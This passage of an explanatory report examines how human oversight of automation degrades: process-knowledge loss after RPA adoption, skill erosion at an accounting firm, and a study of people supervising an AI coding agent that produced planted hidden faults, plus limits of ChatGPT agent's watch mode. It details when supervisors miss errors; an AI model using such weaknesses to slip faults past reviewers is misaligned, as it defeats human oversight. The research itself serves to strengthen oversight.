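Waddoups also told Hurst that almost none of the companies the team surveyed had a framework for developing and managing robots. Kogan, Kokina and colleagues (2024) found more structure when they interviewed 20 RPA programme managers for *RPA in Accounting Risk and Internal Control*. Control ranged from fully centralised to entirely decentralised, but oversight included risk assessments written for accounting robots and specialised monitoring of their performance. These interviews probably missed the companies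 with the weakest oversight, because a company with an RPA programme manager has at least put somebody in charge. Neither team measured how common unknown robots are.

### How employees forget a process

A robot handles the routine cases and passes the exceptions to people. After a while, those people haven't worked on a routine case for months, yet they have to judge the hardest ones.

Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn (2023), in *Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?*, interviewed seven RPA experts about the loss of process knowledge. One, an automation architect in healthcare, said that people who let the robot do everything tend to forget the process within six months to a year. When a developer in education went back to a team with a question, the team said nobody there had done the task for two years. Even employees who shared a process with a robot lost knowledge of it, because they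 stopped practising the robot's part.

The process can also change after the robot takes over. One interviewee described an identity check that used to require only a driving-licence number and now also requires the card number. A developer updates the robot, but employees who no longer do the check may never hear about the new rule. Someone who remembered the old process perfectly would then accept a check without the card number.

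The experts disagreed about the remedy. One was confident that written documentation would preserve the knowledge even if the experts left. Another also relied on documentation but said it couldn't beat hands-on experience. All seven worked on automation or process improvement, not in the teams that had handed over their tasks, so they were describing forgetting in other people. The estimate of six months to a year is one person's impression.

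*What Do You See in Your Bot?* (Oshri and Plugge, 2021) describes how exceptions were handled at KAS Bank in the Netherlands, where five robots had taken over 20 financial processes. In a trial, 20 percent of transactions ended up as exceptions, so a robot handling 2,000 transactions a week would leave about 400 for people to repair. Staff had previously assessed the incoming data and typed every field. Now they corrected a list of faults one at a time and could see little of the original data. Some found this so discouraging that they looked for other work.

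The equivalent for a hotel claim would be a message that the cost centre is missing, without the bill or trip details. The employee could clear the exception by entering a valid code without knowing whether it was the right one. In the review formula, the share of errors that reviewers catch would fall, even though nobody had changed the checkpoint.

### Seven years with accounting software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed case. It draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at an accounting firm that had used specialised software for seven years and then removed it. The software tracked clients' buildings, machines and other fixed assets. It wasn't an RPA robot, because it did its own calculations and didn't click through other programs. But the accountants were in a similar position to a robot's supervisor,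 because they were legally responsible for the reports it produced.

This kind of accounting is difficult because a company may write off the same machine at different rates in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose it writes off 10,000 euros in its accounts one year and 15,000 in its tax return. Somebody has to record the 5,000 difference and track it in later years. From 2008 the software did this automatically and produced a report that matched the tax office's own form.

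The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped examining its reports before submitting them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the software suggested. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function. The firm sent one employee to outside courses to keep everyone's knowledge up to date, but another accountant recalled tuning out when that employee passed on the lessons. When asked later whether this had been dangerous, one of the most experienced accountants said no, because the software worked.

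In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The employee who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, and the accountants hadn't known that the old software used to record them. Consultants from the software's vendor had to trace the missing figures.

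If the old software had left out those differences while it was still in use, the accountants would probably have missed that too, because they didn't know the figures should be there.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a circle in which each step strengthens the next:

```
more reliance on the software
  -> less checking and learning
  -> less skill
  -> the task becomes harder to do by hand
  -> more reliance on the software
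```

The work was getting done faster and without visible errors, so the firm's managers also saw no reason to insist on training.

The accountants did recover their skills. They studied the tax rules and the software's manual, used old spreadsheets to work out the software's method, and attended courses that the managers now made compulsory. They were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

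This is strong evidence that a firm can lose knowledge without noticing, but it comes from a single firm. The researchers arrived after the software had gone and relied on what people remembered, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills beforehand. Two of the accountants had also joined around the time the software arrived, so they had never learned the finer points by hand. A new employee who starts work beside a browser agent could likewise have no earlier skill for a refresher course to restore.

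### Where people keep or gain knowledge

Some employees at KAS Bank learned more about their work after the robots arrived. They investigated why the robots failed and helped developers redesign the process. The bank also appointed "process champions", who taught colleagues how a whole process worked and reviewed the robots' performance every two months. According to Oshri and Plugge, employees had mostly known only their own steps before the robots, so few had a complete understanding of the process to lose. The evidence for this improvement comes from interviews with managers, designers and process experts, and the researchers didn't test what anyone knew.

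Attended software can teach a task too, as it did for the CoScripter user who memorised a reporting script.

*Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, a later doctoral paper by Mirispelakotuwa, helps explain how both things can happen. It distinguishes between knowing the order of steps, knowing the circumstances that affect them, and having hands-on experience. Employees keep some of this knowledge after automation, and early results suggest that the loss depends on how much of the work the robot does. An employee beside an attended robot sees the steps in order every time, so they might remember the order but lose practice with unusual bills. This is a guess, since none of these researchers compared attended robots with unattended ones.

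### Repeated work with a coding agent

Supervisors' knowledge fades over months or years, but their attention could fade within a single session. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. The task was Python programming, so the study's error rates can't be applied to web forms.

Each participant completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that an automatic check caught, and one with a hidden fault that it missed. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had really performed.

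In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its program ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Oversight improved over the session, with participants fixing 10 of 36 hidden faults (28 percent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds but recognised the fault more often in the second. Practice may have helped. Learning their results probably did too, but supervisors at work are seldom told which mistakes they have just missed.

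One comparison suggests that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent wrote one correct program in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the group that fixed 1 of 11 had only six people. The paper's overall percentages also imply one more success than these counts do, which would matter in such a small group. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it needs a larger test.

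People rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, and seeing their first-round results didn't significantly change this.

Programming skill did make a difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. However, the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for office work, a supervisor who forgets how to do the job can't count on years of using the agent to make up for the lost skill.

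### Rules that require the user to watch

OpenAI used watch mode to require users' attention, pausing ChatGPT agent when they became inactive. But inactivity may be a poor sign of inattention. In the programming study, participants who fixed a hidden fault had spent 62 percent of the task without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may well have been reading or thinking. Pausing an agent whenever the user stops typing could therefore interrupt the most careful supervisors. How often this happened with watch mode would depend on how long users could be inactive before the agent paused.

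Better sensors might not solve the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing with a watch. Neither set of measurements reliably distinguished people who fixed a fault from those who missed it. A camera could therefore confirm that a user was looking at an expense claim without showing whether they would notice a wrong amount.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants fixed the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. But fixing a fault itself takes time, so forcing everyone to wait longer wouldn't necessarily help them find one.

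There seems to be no published test of whether watch mode helped people catch more mistakes. Watch mode probably kept somebody nearby who could stop the agent after an obvious error, such as opening the wrong account, but it couldn't supply knowledge the user lacked. The accountants would have been no better at finding the missing tax differences if their software had required them to keep looking at the screen.

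ChatGPT's requests for permission and confirmation need the user's attention only at certain moments, so people can probably stay attentive to them for longer than they could watch continuously. But most of these requests will come after a run of correct work, when participants in the programming study seemed least likely to find a hidden fault.
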